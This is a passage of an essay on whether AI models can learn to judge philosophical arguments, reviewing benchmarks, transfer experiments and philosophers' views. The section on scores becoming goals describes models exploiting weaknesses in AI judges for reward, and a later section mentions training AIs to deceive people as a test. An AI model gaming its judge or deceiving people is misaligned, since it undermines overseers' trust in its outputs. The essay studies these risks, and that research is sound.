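LMCA also tests only how well models judge arguments, and a good judge of objections may be bad at thinking of them. To test how well models think of objections, Cooper and colleagues have one model write a new objection to a position and a second model rate it after seeing experts' ratings of existing objections to the same position. They report that the second model's ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add this test to the index. The test would come closer to what philosophers do, but models would both write and rate the objections.

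### Skill and opinion in decision theory

DTBench also includes 130 questions with no agreed answer, such as whether to take one box or two in Newcomb's problem. They don't count towards the score, but Epoch AI records how often each model's answers match evidential decision theory. These records can show whether models that do better on the checkable questions also tend to give particular answers to the open ones.

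An example with copies shows the difference between the two kinds of question. Suppose you and an exact copy of you must each choose, separately, between keeping $1 and having $5 sent to the other. You are certain to choose alike. The question of how much each of you will have if you both send the money has one correct answer, $5. But decision theories disagree about whether you should send it. Evidential decision theory recommends sending it, because if you do, you will get $5 rather than $1. Causal decision theory recommends keeping the dollar, because that leaves you a dollar richer whatever your copy does. A person can answer every question like the first correctly and still take either side on whether to send the money.

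Suppose that models with higher DTBench scores favoured evidential decision theory. This might be because better reasoners are more likely to recognise that the theory is correct, and we should not ignore what good reasoners think. But the higher-scoring models may also have been trained on more of the same literature, or have picked up the opinions of the people who write about these problems most often. Companies can also influence a model's attitudes by training it to be cooperative, since evidential decision theory recommends cooperating with copies of oneself. And because newer models tend to score higher, any opinion that has become more common among models over time will correlate with skill.

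Agreement among many experts is strong evidence when they reached their views independently. Language models learn from much of the same text, and developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a hundred models that agree about Newcomb's problem may provide little more evidence than one. Better evidence would be a model changing its answer after finding a mistake in an argument, if philosophers on both sides then agreed that it was a mistake.

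LMCA's raters face the same difficulty when an objection simply denies that one should take only the closed box. To score it for correctness, they have to rely on their own view of Newcomb's problem. A model that agrees with them will then look like the better judge, even if another model understands the dispute equally well.

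## Does training on checkable tasks improve reasoning about unsettled questions?

To find out whether learning logic improves judgment, which correlations can't show, researchers can train a model on a checkable task and compare it with the original. Several groups have done this, but mostly tested their models on other tasks with answer keys. Transfer is fairly common when the test resembles the training, but it gets smaller and less reliable as the two become less similar.

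### From one logic exercise to another

Rabern and colleagues taught a small Llama model, with three billion parameters, to translate sentences into symbols and to build countermodels, two skills that together provide a way to test logical validity. They trained one copy of the model on 100,000 translations, another on 100,000 countermodels, and a third on both sets.

Both copies trained on translation became good at it. Countermodel scores rose by 15.7 percentage points in the copy trained only on countermodels and by 25.6 in the copy trained on both tasks. But all three copies got worse at judging validity, with scores falling by 4.3 points after training on translation alone, 6.4 after countermodels alone and 5.7 after both.

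The trained model often failed to choose any answer, so its lower scores don't show that it reasoned less well, but they do show that it didn't combine the two skills. It had learned to copy finished formulas and structures, and nothing in the training required it to use them to judge an argument, which a human student might also have needed to be told to do.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own reasoning, a program checks the final answer, and training strengthens whatever tends to produce correct answers. In *REASONING GYM*, Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a Qwen model of about the same size on puzzles that software generates and marks. Training on logic puzzles raised its score on pattern puzzles from 11.6% to 24.9% and on problems about networks from 19.8% to 28.9%, although its score on games fell from 8.4% to 7.6%. Training on step-by-step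 procedures more than doubled its algebra score.

So practice on one kind of checkable problem can help with other kinds, perhaps just by teaching the habit of working carefully towards an answer. How much it helps depends on the model. The same mathematical training raised Qwen's score on a separate mathematics test by 9.7 points and a Llama model's by 1.1. All the questions on these tests have right answers, so the results don't show whether the practice helps with questions that don't have one.

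### From reconstruction to judging arguments

Ryu and colleagues ran an experiment closer to philosophy. They trained models on fewer than 3,000 argument reconstructions from Arguinas, a dataset they had built with their GAAR engine, and then gave the models seven tests of critical thinking.

The researchers trained some models on Arguinas and then on each test's own training examples, and compared them with models trained only on the test's examples. They also trained models that could already follow instructions on Arguinas, then tested them without training them on the tests' examples. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points.

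| Test | What the model has to do | 4B model, with test examples | 8B model, with test examples | Qwen3-4B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebisArgQuality20 | Choose the better of two arguments | +1.6 | +2.8 | +1.8 | +11.5 |
| UKPConvArg2 | Compare how convincing two arguments are | +0.4 | +0.4 | +2.6 | +0.1 |
| WebisCMV20 | Predict whether an argument persuaded people online | +2.2 | +3.4 | +0.9 | +2.0 |
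| ArgsNovel | Decide whether a conclusion adds anything new | +0.5 | +0.3 | +4.3 | −2.2 |
| ArgRC | Identify an implicit premise | +4.2 | +1.0 | +2.1 | +4.3 |
| LegalArg | Judge an answer to a question of civil procedure | +11.3 | +8.2 | −3.7 | +1.5 |
| ReClor | Answer multiple-choice reasoning questions | +4.9 | +1.0 | −0.3 | +3.7 |

Twenty-five of the 28 changes are improvements, which is unlikely to be luck, but the typical gain is only about two points. Two of the three biggest gains are on the legal test, which has just 98 questions. Some of the improvement seems to come from training on the arguments themselves. Training the 4B model on the argument texts without reconstructions raised its ReClor score nearly as much as training with them did, and its WebisArgQuality20 score slightly more. This explanation fits the 8B model less well, because training on the texts alone lowered its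 scores on four of the seven tests.

Of the seven tests, the two on comparing arguments and the one on predicting persuasion come closest to unsettled questions, since people often debate matters with no agreed answer. But their answer keys are based on which arguments ordinary readers preferred or found persuasive, and bad arguments often persuade people. Even with the extra training, no model scored above 57% on the persuasion test, which uses yes-or-no questions. The other four tests have a fixed answer for each item. None of the seven compares a model's judgment with that of people who are good at philosophy.

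Ryu and colleagues also varied the training data, and their results suggest that the benefit depends on how closely the data resemble the test. Reconstructions with many implicit premises helped most on the test of finding an implicit premise, while those with few helped most on ReClor, where the text states most of the premises. Training on long or fallacious arguments made the average results worse, which the researchers attributed to the tests containing few of either. This is discouraging for philosophy, because philosophers write long arguments and their readers have to notice mistakes.

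More encouragingly, training on reconstruction made some later learning more efficient. After training on Arguinas, the 8B model needed only a quarter of the persuasion test's training examples to match a model trained on all of them. Expert ratings of philosophical arguments are scarce, so needing fewer of them would be valuable, even if training on reconstruction did little by itself.

### Objections and replies, by the rules

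Suppose a witness says she saw the suspect in London, and we conclude that the suspect was there. If we learn that the witness is very short-sighted, we withdraw the conclusion, and if we then learn that she was wearing her glasses, we may restore it. This is *defeasible* reasoning, in which new information can defeat a conclusion that was reasonable before. Philosophical debates look more like this than like proofs in first-order logic.

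*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) turned defeasible reasoning into checkable tasks. Models were given sets of formal rules, with exceptions and priorities, and software worked out which claims survived. Some tasks asked the model to analyse a dispute, for example by saying which claims survive. Others asked it to intervene, for example by adding something that would defeat or defend a claim.

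The researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on freshly generated problems, and its success rate on 1,440 new ones rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the improvement was in the interventions, where success rose from 24.4% to 80.0%, while on analysis it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%. The model seems to have become much better at finding a move that wins the case but not much better at judging which side is winning. A larger gain on analysis than on interventions would have been more encouraging for judgment on unsettled questions.

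On other groups' tests of defeasible reasoning, the gains were small:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| BoardgameQA: resolving conflicts between sources | 92.8% | 93.9% |
| LogicNMR: rules with exceptions | 94.1% | 95.5% |
| δ-NLI: whether new evidence strengthens or weakens an inference | 82.4% | 84.4% |
| DEFREASING: what members of a category inherit from it | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| Belief-R: revising a conclusion after new evidence | 49.9% | 49.6% |

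BoardgameQA and LogicNMR state their rules and exceptions explicitly, as the training problems do, and the model had little room to improve on either. δ-NLI is closer to weighing an objection in ordinary language, but part of the gain on δ-NLI came from the trained model giving a readable answer more often. On Belief-R, the model almost never revised an earlier conclusion when the evidence called for it, before or after training. It also got worse at some LogicBench questions about exceptions and priorities, dropping more than six points in two categories.

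This was a single training run on one small model, so a larger model might have carried over more. But one type of intervention required the model to rank premises in a way it hardly ever tried. Only 1 of its 2,480 attempts during training earned a reward, and the trained model solved none of these problems. Rewards can make a good move more frequent only once the model has tried it. This limit could matter a lot in philosophy, where the best reply to an argument may be a distinction that nobody has drawn.

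### From mathematics to open-ended requests

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested transfer between less similar tasks. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 questions each and varied both the questions and the reward. The reward depended either on whether the final answer was correct or on a score from a *reward model*, which had been trained on human preferences to rate whole answers. The table shows the results on MATH500, a mathematics test, and AlpacaEval 2, where a judge model compares answers to open-ended requests.

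| Training questions | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics | Correct answer | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8% | 34.3% |
| Academic questions from the web | Correct answer | 77.6% | 35.1% |
| Academic questions from the web | Reward model | 78.6% | 47.8% |
| Open-ended requests | Reward model | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on mathematics alone raised the open-ended score by more than 25 points. The original model had learned only to continue text, so much of the gain may have come from learning to give a complete answer rather than from transfer of mathematical reasoning. Another copy, trained with 1,000 open-ended requests and a reward model, reached 34.8%.

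Beyond that point, more checkable training seems to add little. An existing model trained on 46 times as many academic questions, again with rewards for correct answers, scored only 30.3%. Transfer in the other direction was much better. The copy trained on open-ended requests did about as well at mathematics as the copy trained on it. When the open-ended copy was then trained on mathematics with rewards for correct answers, its AlpacaEval score fell from 61.2% to 52.2%, although its score on a second test of open-ended requests held up.

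These scores depend heavily on the judge. When the researchers used Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge instead, the mathematics copy's score fell from 29.9% to 8.9% and the open-ended copy's fell from 61.2% to 21.9%. The order stayed the same, so the main comparison is probably sound. It is less certain that the result applies to philosophy, because answering an everyday request pleasantly and helpfully may take little of the care needed to judge whether an objection works, and a reward model that has learned what people like could easily reward a popular bad argument.

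### Does thinking for longer help?

Reasoning models often do better on checkable tasks when they "think" at length before answering. Gemma 4 31B's score on the ArgGYM problems rose from 14.4% to 27.3% when Deveci and colleagues switched thinking on. Qwen3-32B, which scored 89% at building countermodels, wrote on average 7.5 times as much reasoning as the models Rabern and colleagues compared it with.

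In 2025 Cooper and colleagues checked whether thinking also helps models judge philosophical arguments. They compared ten pairs of models on LMCA, their set of expert-rated objections. Each pair was the same model, or two closely related ones, with and without thinking. Thinking lowered the ranking error in six pairs, raised it in three and made no difference in one. On average the error fell by about 0.001, compared with an error of 0.173 for random guessing. Claude Opus 4's error fell from 0.099 to 0.094, while Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 0.098 to 0.112.

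Cooper and colleagues' "best guess" is that developers train thinking mainly on mathematics and code, and that this training doesn't generalise to conceptual questions. They may be right, but the comparison tests this only weakly. The models without thinking mode also wrote out an analysis before giving their ratings, as Opus 4 did when it misjudged the objection about Aunt Dahlia's beliefs, so the experiment measured the benefit of extra reasoning. And where users can switch thinking on and off, the same trained network produces both sets of ratings. If training on mathematics had made the network a better judge, it could have improved both sets, and the comparison would not have shown the improvement.

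*Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* later compared two 2026 models' ranking errors on LMCA when they gave a rating immediately and when they first reasoned step by step in writing. Reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.8's error by nearly a quarter, from 0.065 to 0.050. Qwen 3.6-27B improved less, from 0.108 to 0.100.

This was a small evaluation, but it suggests that a strong model can use written reasoning to judge philosophical arguments better. It doesn't contradict the 2025 result, which was about whether more reasoning helps, because this evaluation compared some reasoning with none. It also doesn't show how Opus 4.8 learned to reason usefully about such arguments. The model could have learned this from mathematics, the philosophy it had read, or training on something much closer to the test.

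A direct experiment would measure a model's LMCA score before and after training on logic or argument reconstruction. This should take little extra work, since Ryu and colleagues and Deveci and colleagues already have trained and untrained versions of their models. To tell whether any gain came from the logic, researchers would also need to give another copy the same amount of training on something else, such as chemistry.

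### Training on the experts' ratings

The other approach is to train directly on expert judgment rather than on a proxy. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* trained Qwen 3.6-27B to predict the LMCA ratings as a single digit from 0 to 9. It rewarded near misses as well as exact matches, because an expert who gives an objection 0.7 might as easily have given it 0.6.

In all five training runs, each using a different division of the data, the model got better at ranking objections it hadn't seen. On average, training closed about half the gap between the original model and Opus 4.8. In one division, training on 343 rated objections reduced the model's error from 0.111 to 0.076. A longer run on only 262 of them brought it down to 0.053.

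Most of the improvement came from no longer giving high scores to bad objections. One set of test items included 58 model-written objections that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower. The original model scored 29% of these at 0.9 or higher, and the trained model scored none of them that high. For equally poor objections by human writers, the figures were 10% and zero.

The original model may have treated fluent, confident prose as good argument, in which case the training might only have taught it to discount the way models write. The researchers tested this by rewording the objections, and the improvement remained. It mostly remained after translation into Mandarin too, although the trained model did worse than the original in two of the five divisions, which the longer run seemed to fix. These checks rule out simple memorisation of phrases, but not reliance on cues that survive rewording,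 such as bad objections tending to be vague.

A few hundred ratings is very little data compared with 100,000 logic exercises. If so few ratings can halve a model's error, the model could probably already recognise many of the bad objections but wasn't using that ability. More practice with countermodels would not obviously have helped.

But direct training has a drawback that training on a proxy avoids. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of LMCA's arguments and was the only rater for many of them, so a model that learns to predict the ratings may be learning Cooper's habits and the rubric's conventions along with good judgment. LMCA is then no longer an independent criterion measure for that model. Other experts would have to rate new arguments under their own standards to show how much of the model's improvement is philosophical.

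### When the score becomes the goal

Ryu and colleagues' own results show that training can improve a proxy without improving its target. After training on Arguinas, their 8B model produced logically valid reconstructions 95.0% of the time, compared with 25.8% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B without thinking. But a judge model rated the ordinary model's reconstructions as more faithful to the original text in 64% of comparisons, excluding ties.

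For example, in one argument from the dataset, someone defends animal experiments by listing the medical breakthroughs they have produced. The reconstruction has the conclusion that we should not ban all animal testing, and it includes the premise that if animal experimentation saves human lives, we should not ban it. This premise makes the argument valid, but the whole ethical dispute is over whether to accept it. A model trained on thousands of examples like this can learn to write such premises without learning when an author would accept them.

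Before training, logical validity may have been a reasonable sign of quality. Suppose that a model makes a quarter of its reconstructions valid, and that 60% of the valid ones are faithful, compared with 40% of the others. A tester who prefers the valid ones will do better than one who picks at random. Overall, the proportion that are faithful is

0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 45%.

Now suppose training teaches the model to add a connecting premise to every reconstruction. All its reconstructions become valid, and a tester relying on the old pattern expects 60% of them to be faithful. The true figure is still 45%, or lower if the new premises misrepresent the author. Validity was informative before training only because the model usually achieved it by understanding the text, whereas the trained model can achieve it more easily by adding a premise.

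Ryu and colleagues did not reward validity directly, and they screened their examples for faithfulness. Still, GAAR's reconstructions were more faithful than the trained model's in 60.5% of comparisons. The small model apparently copied the form of its examples better than the judgment behind them. Rewarding validity alone would probably have made the problem worse, just as training on false theorems taught another small model to offer "counterexamples" to true ones.

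A better judge doesn't remove the danger. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained models on rewards from an AI judge that didn't reason before scoring. That judge's scores for the models rose while a stronger judge's scores fell. The researchers also found that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test poorly predicted how well it worked as a source of rewards.

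The same could happen with the judge that learned from LMCA. Its developers hope to use it to train models to write good arguments, and they expect those models to find ways to exploit its weaknesses. The objections that experts have already rated weren't written to fool this judge. But a model rewarded by the judge will try thousands of objections, and training will strengthen whichever ones score well, including bad ones that the judge overrates. The developers could catch this by regularly asking experts to rate a sample of the new objections and keeping those ratings out of the training.

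## What does philosophical judgment need beyond the checkable skills?

Expert ratings are scarce, and a model can learn to exploit a judge trained on them. If good reasoning were the same for all questions, developers could instead find the models that reason best about questions with checkable answers and trust them on the rest. Some philosophers and AI researchers think good reasoning is roughly the same across questions. Others think judgment on unsettled questions also depends on the reasoner's starting points, which checking cannot correct.

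### The case for one kind of reasoning

Timothy Williamson, who defended philosophers' verdicts on cases, also thinks that philosophy is a science. In *Armchair Philosophy*, Williamson (2019) compares it with mathematics, which doesn't use experiments either. Mathematicians can prove their answers and philosophers usually can't, but Williamson argues that every proof rests on first principles, which mathematicians accept without proof. Bertrand Russell noticed in 1907 that the principles he needed were not all self-evident, and concluded that we believe them because we can see their consequences are true.

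Physicists accept a theory for much the same reason. They use *abduction*, or inference to the best explanation, which means preferring the theory that explains the most from the fewest and simplest principles. Williamson thinks philosophers can choose between theories this way too. Where a subject is too messy for general laws, they can build simplified models, as biologists do. To explain why species have two sexes and not three, a biologist can model how a three-sex species would fare.

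*Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* (2026), an essay on LessWrong, applies this view to AI. It argues that an AI that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy, because the methods overlap. Philosophy also advances by many small contributions, which many copies of a model could make at once. In *Foundations and Extensions of Logic*, Liu, Wen and Ren (2026) interviewed Williamson, who said that AI could already imitate a "moderately competent" professional philosopher and might one day overtake people.

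Williamson thinks philosophy resembles physics mainly in having to choose between theories, and a test of whether conclusions follow doesn't measure that. A better proxy for philosophical judgment might give a model the evidence that scientists had at some past date and check whether it favours the theory that scientists later accepted. Williamson also told Liu and colleagues that the logical results most useful in philosophy tend to be very basic, and that most of what logic journals publish isn't useful to philosophers. This is one logician's impression, but it fits the idea that philosophers need some logic and gain little from learning much more.

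### Let the best reasoners answer the rest

In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the future of AI, suggested testing rules of reasoning on questions with knowable answers, then having AIs follow the best rules on harder questions. One such rule is to ask what you would conclude about a political dispute if the parties swapped places.

Another rule of reasoning is to state your hypothesis before you collect the data. Shulman said that only about half of the studies in prestigious journals may hold up when repeated. But some journals now accept studies based on their plans, before anyone knows the results, and those studies seem to hold up about as often as their statistics predict. So we can find out whether a rule of reasoning works.

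Shulman wants the rules to be few and simple, because a long enough list could covertly build in the desired answer to every question. He would also train AIs to deceive people while obeying the rules, to test whether the rules prevent deception.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog describes a later version of the plan in the guest post for Forethought on whether AI can do philosophy. Developers would train several superintelligent AIs with different "epistemic constitutions". One might give heavy weight to intuitions about particular cases, while another might prefer simple theories even when they fit the data less well. The developers would see which AIs did best at mathematics, science and forecasting, and then ask those AIs about philosophy.

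This plan doesn't require anyone to agree on philosophical answers in advance, and some bad habits probably harm judgment in every field. Bentham's Bulldog mentions our tendency to neglect the scale of a problem because we can't picture it. That habit will cause mistakes in both forecasting and ethics.

However, the contest can separate two constitutions only if they lead to different answers to checkable questions. Suppose two AIs differ only when a simple moral principle conflicts with a strong verdict about a case. One gives up the principle and the other gives up the verdict. No question in physics depends on this difference, so the two AIs would tie in the contest.

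Suppose instead that they differ in how much they value simplicity in general. Then which one does better may depend on the science. Williamson told Liu and colleagues that mathematics, and perhaps fundamental physics, has informative laws without exceptions, while biology has practically none. He expects ethics to be more like biology. An AI that excelled at physics might therefore favor utilitarianism, a simple theory with some hard-to-believe consequences, and one that excelled at biology might prefer a moral theory with many exceptions. Deciding which to trust about ethics would take philosophical judgment.

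Bentham's Bulldog admits that reaching right answers in morality may require the right starting intuitions as well as good reasoning, but thinks the plan brings us about as close as we can get. A reader disagreed in the comments at Forethought, arguing that if philosophy differs from checkable subjects in relevant ways, we should think carefully about the differences and adjust for them. Bentham's Bulldog replied that testers could add philosophical questions whose answers they are confident of. The reader responded that we can also ask whether an AI's rules of reasoning are plausible in themselves.

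Both suggestions seem sensible, but they work only if the testers are already good judges of philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog, for example, claims to know the answer to the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about how confident someone should be that a coin landed heads after a drug has erased her memory of any earlier awakening. Philosophers have argued about it for decades, and many would put the other answer in the answer key.

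### The hedonist runs the argument backwards

The argument from the experience machine concludes that pleasure is not all that matters, because refusing the machine is not irrational. A determined hedonist can accept the conditional premise and argue in the opposite direction:

1. If only pleasure matters, it is irrational to refuse the machine.
2. Only pleasure matters.
3. So it is irrational to refuse the machine.

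This is modus ponens, so it is valid, as is the argument against hedonism, and a solver would accept both. A third philosopher, such as Feldman's hedonist who values true pleasures more than false ones, could reject the conditional premise and keep both hedonism and the right to refuse.

Logic shows that hedonism, the conditional premise and the refusal premise can't all be true. As Gilbert Harman argued, it doesn't show which of them to give up. The checkable skills are very good at exposing the mistake of believing all three, but correcting it takes more than those skills.

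Replacing belief with probability doesn't help. Since at most two of the three claims are true, their probabilities can add up to no more than 200%. Someone who gives 90% to both the conditional premise and the refusal premise can give hedonism at most 20%, while a hedonist who gives 90% to both hedonism and the conditional premise can give the refusal premise at most 20%. Both could pass every consistency check in a test like ACCoRD. Bentham's Bulldog raises the same worry about a superintelligence, which might make its beliefs perfectly coherent and still be wrong because it started from the wrong beliefs.

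Harman also thought that people needn't always remove an inconsistency as soon as they find one. An author might believe each of the 300 claims in a book but also believe that the book contains a mistake. These beliefs can't all be true. But if each claim is 99% likely and the errors are independent, the chance that all 300 are true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. It is therefore sensible for the author to hold all these beliefs, and someone who marked the inconsistency as an error would be wrong.

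A defender of Williamson's view can reply to Liu and colleagues that science is no different. People naturally expect an object whirled in a circle to keep curving after they let go. We learned from physics to abandon that belief, but no rule could have let us predict that we would have to. In philosophy, too, we start with what we already believe and find out along the way what needs correcting.

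That is a fair description of both subjects, but we can't observe whether pleasure is all that matters, as we can observe that a whirled object flies off in a straight line when released. The closest substitute is evidence about the verdicts, such as De Brigard's finding that many people who imagine they are already in the machine would choose to stay. Hedonists can use this finding to explain why refusing to enter seems reasonable. It doesn't settle how much of the verdict that explanation accounts for, and two people who know the experiments equally well can disagree about that.

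### What a theory costs

The metaphysician David Lewis thought that philosophers hardly ever refute a theory conclusively. Its defenders can almost always keep it by accepting something implausible. Arguments show what they would have to accept, but we still have to decide whether the theory is worth keeping on those terms. Lewis allowed that Gettier might have refuted a theory conclusively, but Weatherson was willing to accept the implausible consequences of keeping even that one.

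Lewis believed that every way the world could have been is a real world, as real as ours, with its own inhabitants. As Williamson notes, Lewis argued for this the way scientists argue for a theory. It explained possibility, necessity and several other things with one idea. Lewis admitted that the theory clashed badly with common sense, and he thought its benefits outweighed this drawback. Most philosophers think they don't, but few of them would say that Lewis made a logical mistake.

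Williamson's account of "if" is another example. He is one of the few specialists who think ordinary English "if" is the material conditional of textbook logic. In his interview with Liu and colleagues, he argues that people judge conditionals by supposing the first part and seeing whether they would then accept the second. He claims that this method leads to contradictions, so some of our judgments must be mistaken on any theory. He therefore chooses a very simple theory and attributes the judgments that don't fit it to flaws in the method.

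His critics know the same proofs and the same awkward examples. They disagree with him about how much error it is reasonable to attribute to ordinary speakers for the sake of a simple theory. Both sides would get full marks on a test of whether they had worked out the consequences correctly.

Treating every counterexample as fatal isn't a safe alternative. Williamson, in *Model-Building as a Philosophical Method*, warns that this policy makes philosophy fragile, since one mistaken verdict can sink a true theory. Suppose that philosophers test a true theory on 20 cases, and that each of their verdicts is 95% likely to be right, independently of the others. The chance that at least one verdict wrongly counts against the theory is

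1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

So someone who was excellent at finding apparent counterexamples, but dropped a theory at the first one, would usually reject the truth. Williamson says that a single ridiculous consequence can be enough to dismiss a crude theory, but that one has to understand a well-developed theory from the inside and compare it with its rivals.

Philosophers disagree more than we would expect if training in argument were enough to get these comparisons right. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 39% favoured taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% favoured taking one. On the mind, 52% accepted or leaned towards physicalism, the view that everything is physical, and 32% rejected it or leaned against it. On free will, 59% thought it was compatible with determinism, 19% thought we have a kind of free will that is incompatible with determinism, and 11% thought we have no free will.

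If Newcomb's problem has a right answer, at least three in ten of these philosophers have it wrong, and it is hard to believe they all made elementary mistakes in logic. The survey didn't test anyone's logic, though, so the better logicians could be concentrated on one side. The figures also make philosophy look more divided than it is, because surveys ask about questions still open. Bentham's Bulldog lists some views that philosophers have largely abandoned, such as logical positivism, which held that claims nobody could verify were meaningless. Skill in argument probably did a lot to change philosophers' minds about these views.

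Persistent disagreement may also have a less comfortable explanation. Bentham's Bulldog considers the possibility that an ideal follower of Kant would be neither better nor worse at philosophy than an ideal utilitarian. If so, more skill would make each side's view more sophisticated without bringing them closer together.

### Would an alien philosopher agree with us?

Carlsmith suggests that some good philosophy may depend on how human beings happen to think. For example, our moral concepts may not determine whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. There could be several ways of extending those concepts to the case, none of them objectively correct. Carlsmith thinks we might still care a great deal about having AIs extend them in our way, even though we couldn't say exactly what our way is. Teaching an AI ethics would then be more like raising it in a particular culture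 than teaching it mathematics.

If this is right, an AI could win Shulman's contest and still do ethics in a way that no human would endorse. An intelligent alien would presumably agree with us about prime numbers, and might well agree about how to assess the safety of a new machine, but it might not share our idea of what counts as manipulating someone. A good score on the questions where all competent reasoners agree would be little evidence of how an AI would answer the questions where humans and aliens disagree.

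Williamson would resist this, because he thinks that moral questions have right and wrong answers just as questions in physics do. Bentham's Bulldog replies instead that if moral truth depends on human attitudes, an AI should find it *easier* to discover, because what people would care about under certain conditions is a fact that someone could in principle verify. But nobody can set up the conditions that philosophers usually have in mind, such as knowing all the facts and reflecting for as long as it takes. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, the order of the cases affected even philosophers' general principles, so one person might also reach different views by reflecting along different routes.

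Carlsmith doesn't claim that all philosophy is like this, and says in a footnote that much of it is plausibly just clear thinking, together with logic, attention to the evidence and habits such as preferring simple theories, which have worked in subjects with more objective answers. That is close to Williamson's view. Carlsmith's suggestion that the answers depend on how humans extend their concepts is strongest for ethics. It is weaker for questions such as whether God exists, where the answer surely doesn't depend on this.

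Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety, finds Carlsmith too optimistic. In a comment on the essay, he points out that people disagree so much that a lot of human philosophy must be wrong. An AI that copied our philosophical methods would copy the errors too. Its developers would also have to choose between imposing one tradition on everyone and somehow reproducing all of them, and he finds neither option attractive.

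Wei Dai's deeper worry is that nobody has a good account of what philosophers do when they reason well. *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019) divides philosophical reasoning into proposing ideas, evaluating them, and changing how one does both in response to experience. For example, a philosopher who has read Gettier may start testing every theory of knowledge against lucky guesses and coincidences. Dai sees no reason to be confident that developers could succeed by training a model only to evaluate arguments and then searching for the ones it rates highest. The other two parts are much harder to learn from data, because there are few examples of people proposing good new ideas, and the changes in how philosophers think happen in their heads.

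LMCA tests evaluation, and the counterexample tests cover a small part of proposing ideas. No current test measures whether a model gets better at philosophy by doing it.

A reader of *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct* argues that if philosophy is just one more science, it is odd that we understand its methods so much less well than those of other sciences. Logic and set theory give us a formal account of mathematics, and Solomonoff induction gives us a rougher one of science, but nothing remotely similar exists for philosophy. Solomonoff induction predicts new data by giving more weight to simpler explanations of the old data.

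Williamson could answer that people proved excellent theorems for two thousand years before anyone had a formal theory of proof, but throughout that time they could check one another's proofs. The essay tentatively sides with Wei Dai, and his worry is hard for anyone designing a test to dismiss. In the discussion of his own essay, he says that models could fail on whole classes of philosophical problems that nobody has thought to test because nobody has noticed them yet.

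### What the checks leave out

Any list of the missing skills is therefore provisional. It should include judging premises, because the hedonist and the critic disagree only about those, and weighing considerations, because Lewis and his opponents reached different theories by weighing them differently. An episode from Williamson's career shows two more skills.

Some philosophers hold that every truth can be known. A well-known argument against them is that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known, which is absurd. In his first published paper, Williamson pointed out that the argument fails in intuitionistic logic, which does not include the law that every statement is either true or not. This mattered because some of the philosophers the argument was aimed at accepted that logic. Roy Sorensen asked whether a different proof might still work against them, and Williamson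 then built countermodels to show that no such proof exists.

Any competent logician can check the countermodels. Williamson also had to see that his opponents' choice of logic was relevant to an argument that most people assessed without mentioning that choice, and Sorensen had to choose a question worth answering. In an exam on countermodels, the examiner does both for the student by picking the argument and specifying the logic.

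Seeing relevance is much easier to test than choosing good questions, because it may take years to find out whether a question leads anywhere. LMCA's centrality ratings directly measure the ability to see relevance, although they rely on expert judgment.

The checks also don't test the ability to propose new distinctions. AI Impacts' *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom* treats the ability to divide a subject into useful concepts as the core of philosophical reasoning. That may be an exaggeration, but a good distinction can transform a debate. For example, separating the two readings of "must" transforms the argument about God's foreknowledge.

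Distinctions are as easy to make as logically valid arguments. Anyone can distinguish promises made on Tuesdays from other promises, and a marker could confirm that the distinction is clear. But it is useless because the day of the week makes no difference to the ethics of promising, and one has to understand promising to know that. Good distinctions are often easy to recognise once somebody has drawn them, so expert raters could reward them, but they couldn't write the answer key beforehand without drawing the distinctions themselves.

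### Two arguments meet a filter

Even if the checks can't identify the best philosophy, an examiner might use them to screen out bad arguments before experts read the rest. Here is one that would get through:

1. Either hedonism is false or pigs can fly.
2. Pigs can't fly.
3. So hedonism is false.

The argument is logically valid and uses both premises, neither of which merely repeats the conclusion. If hedonism is false, both premises are true, so the argument is also sound. But it is worthless, because the only reason to accept the "either…or" premise is that one already thinks hedonism is false. A model could produce a million arguments like this for any conclusion. The examiner can't exclude them by banning "either…or" premises, since Singer's argument about animal experiments starts with one.

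In an argument by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room, where she has learned every physical fact about colour vision. One day she leaves and sees something red.

1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she first sees red, she learns something about colour vision.
3. So there are facts about colour vision that aren't physical.

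The argument is invalid as it stands, because Mary could learn something without learning a new fact. Lewis argued that she gains only new abilities, such as imagining and recognising red. Others think that she comes to know an old fact in a new way. Similarly, Lois Lane already knows that Superman can fly but might be astonished to learn that Clark Kent can, although they are the same person. One could repair the argument by adding the premise that whatever Mary learns must be a fact she didn't know before, but the critics deny that premise. Jackson later gave up the conclusion.

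Philosophers still teach the Mary argument forty years later. To answer it, they had to distinguish knowing a fact from having an ability, and a fact from the different ways of thinking about it. A commenter on *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* complains that philosophers are good at asking questions and terrible at answering them, citing Mary as a good question with an unsatisfying answer. That seems too harsh on the answers, since these distinctions are useful whether or not everything is physical.

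An examiner who rejected every argument that failed the validity check would reject Jackson's argument about Mary and accept the one about flying pigs. It would be better to send the failed arguments back for repair. Jackson would then have had to state his missing premise, and readers would have known at once what to argue about. The argument about flying pigs would still pass, so someone with judgment would have to read every argument that passed.
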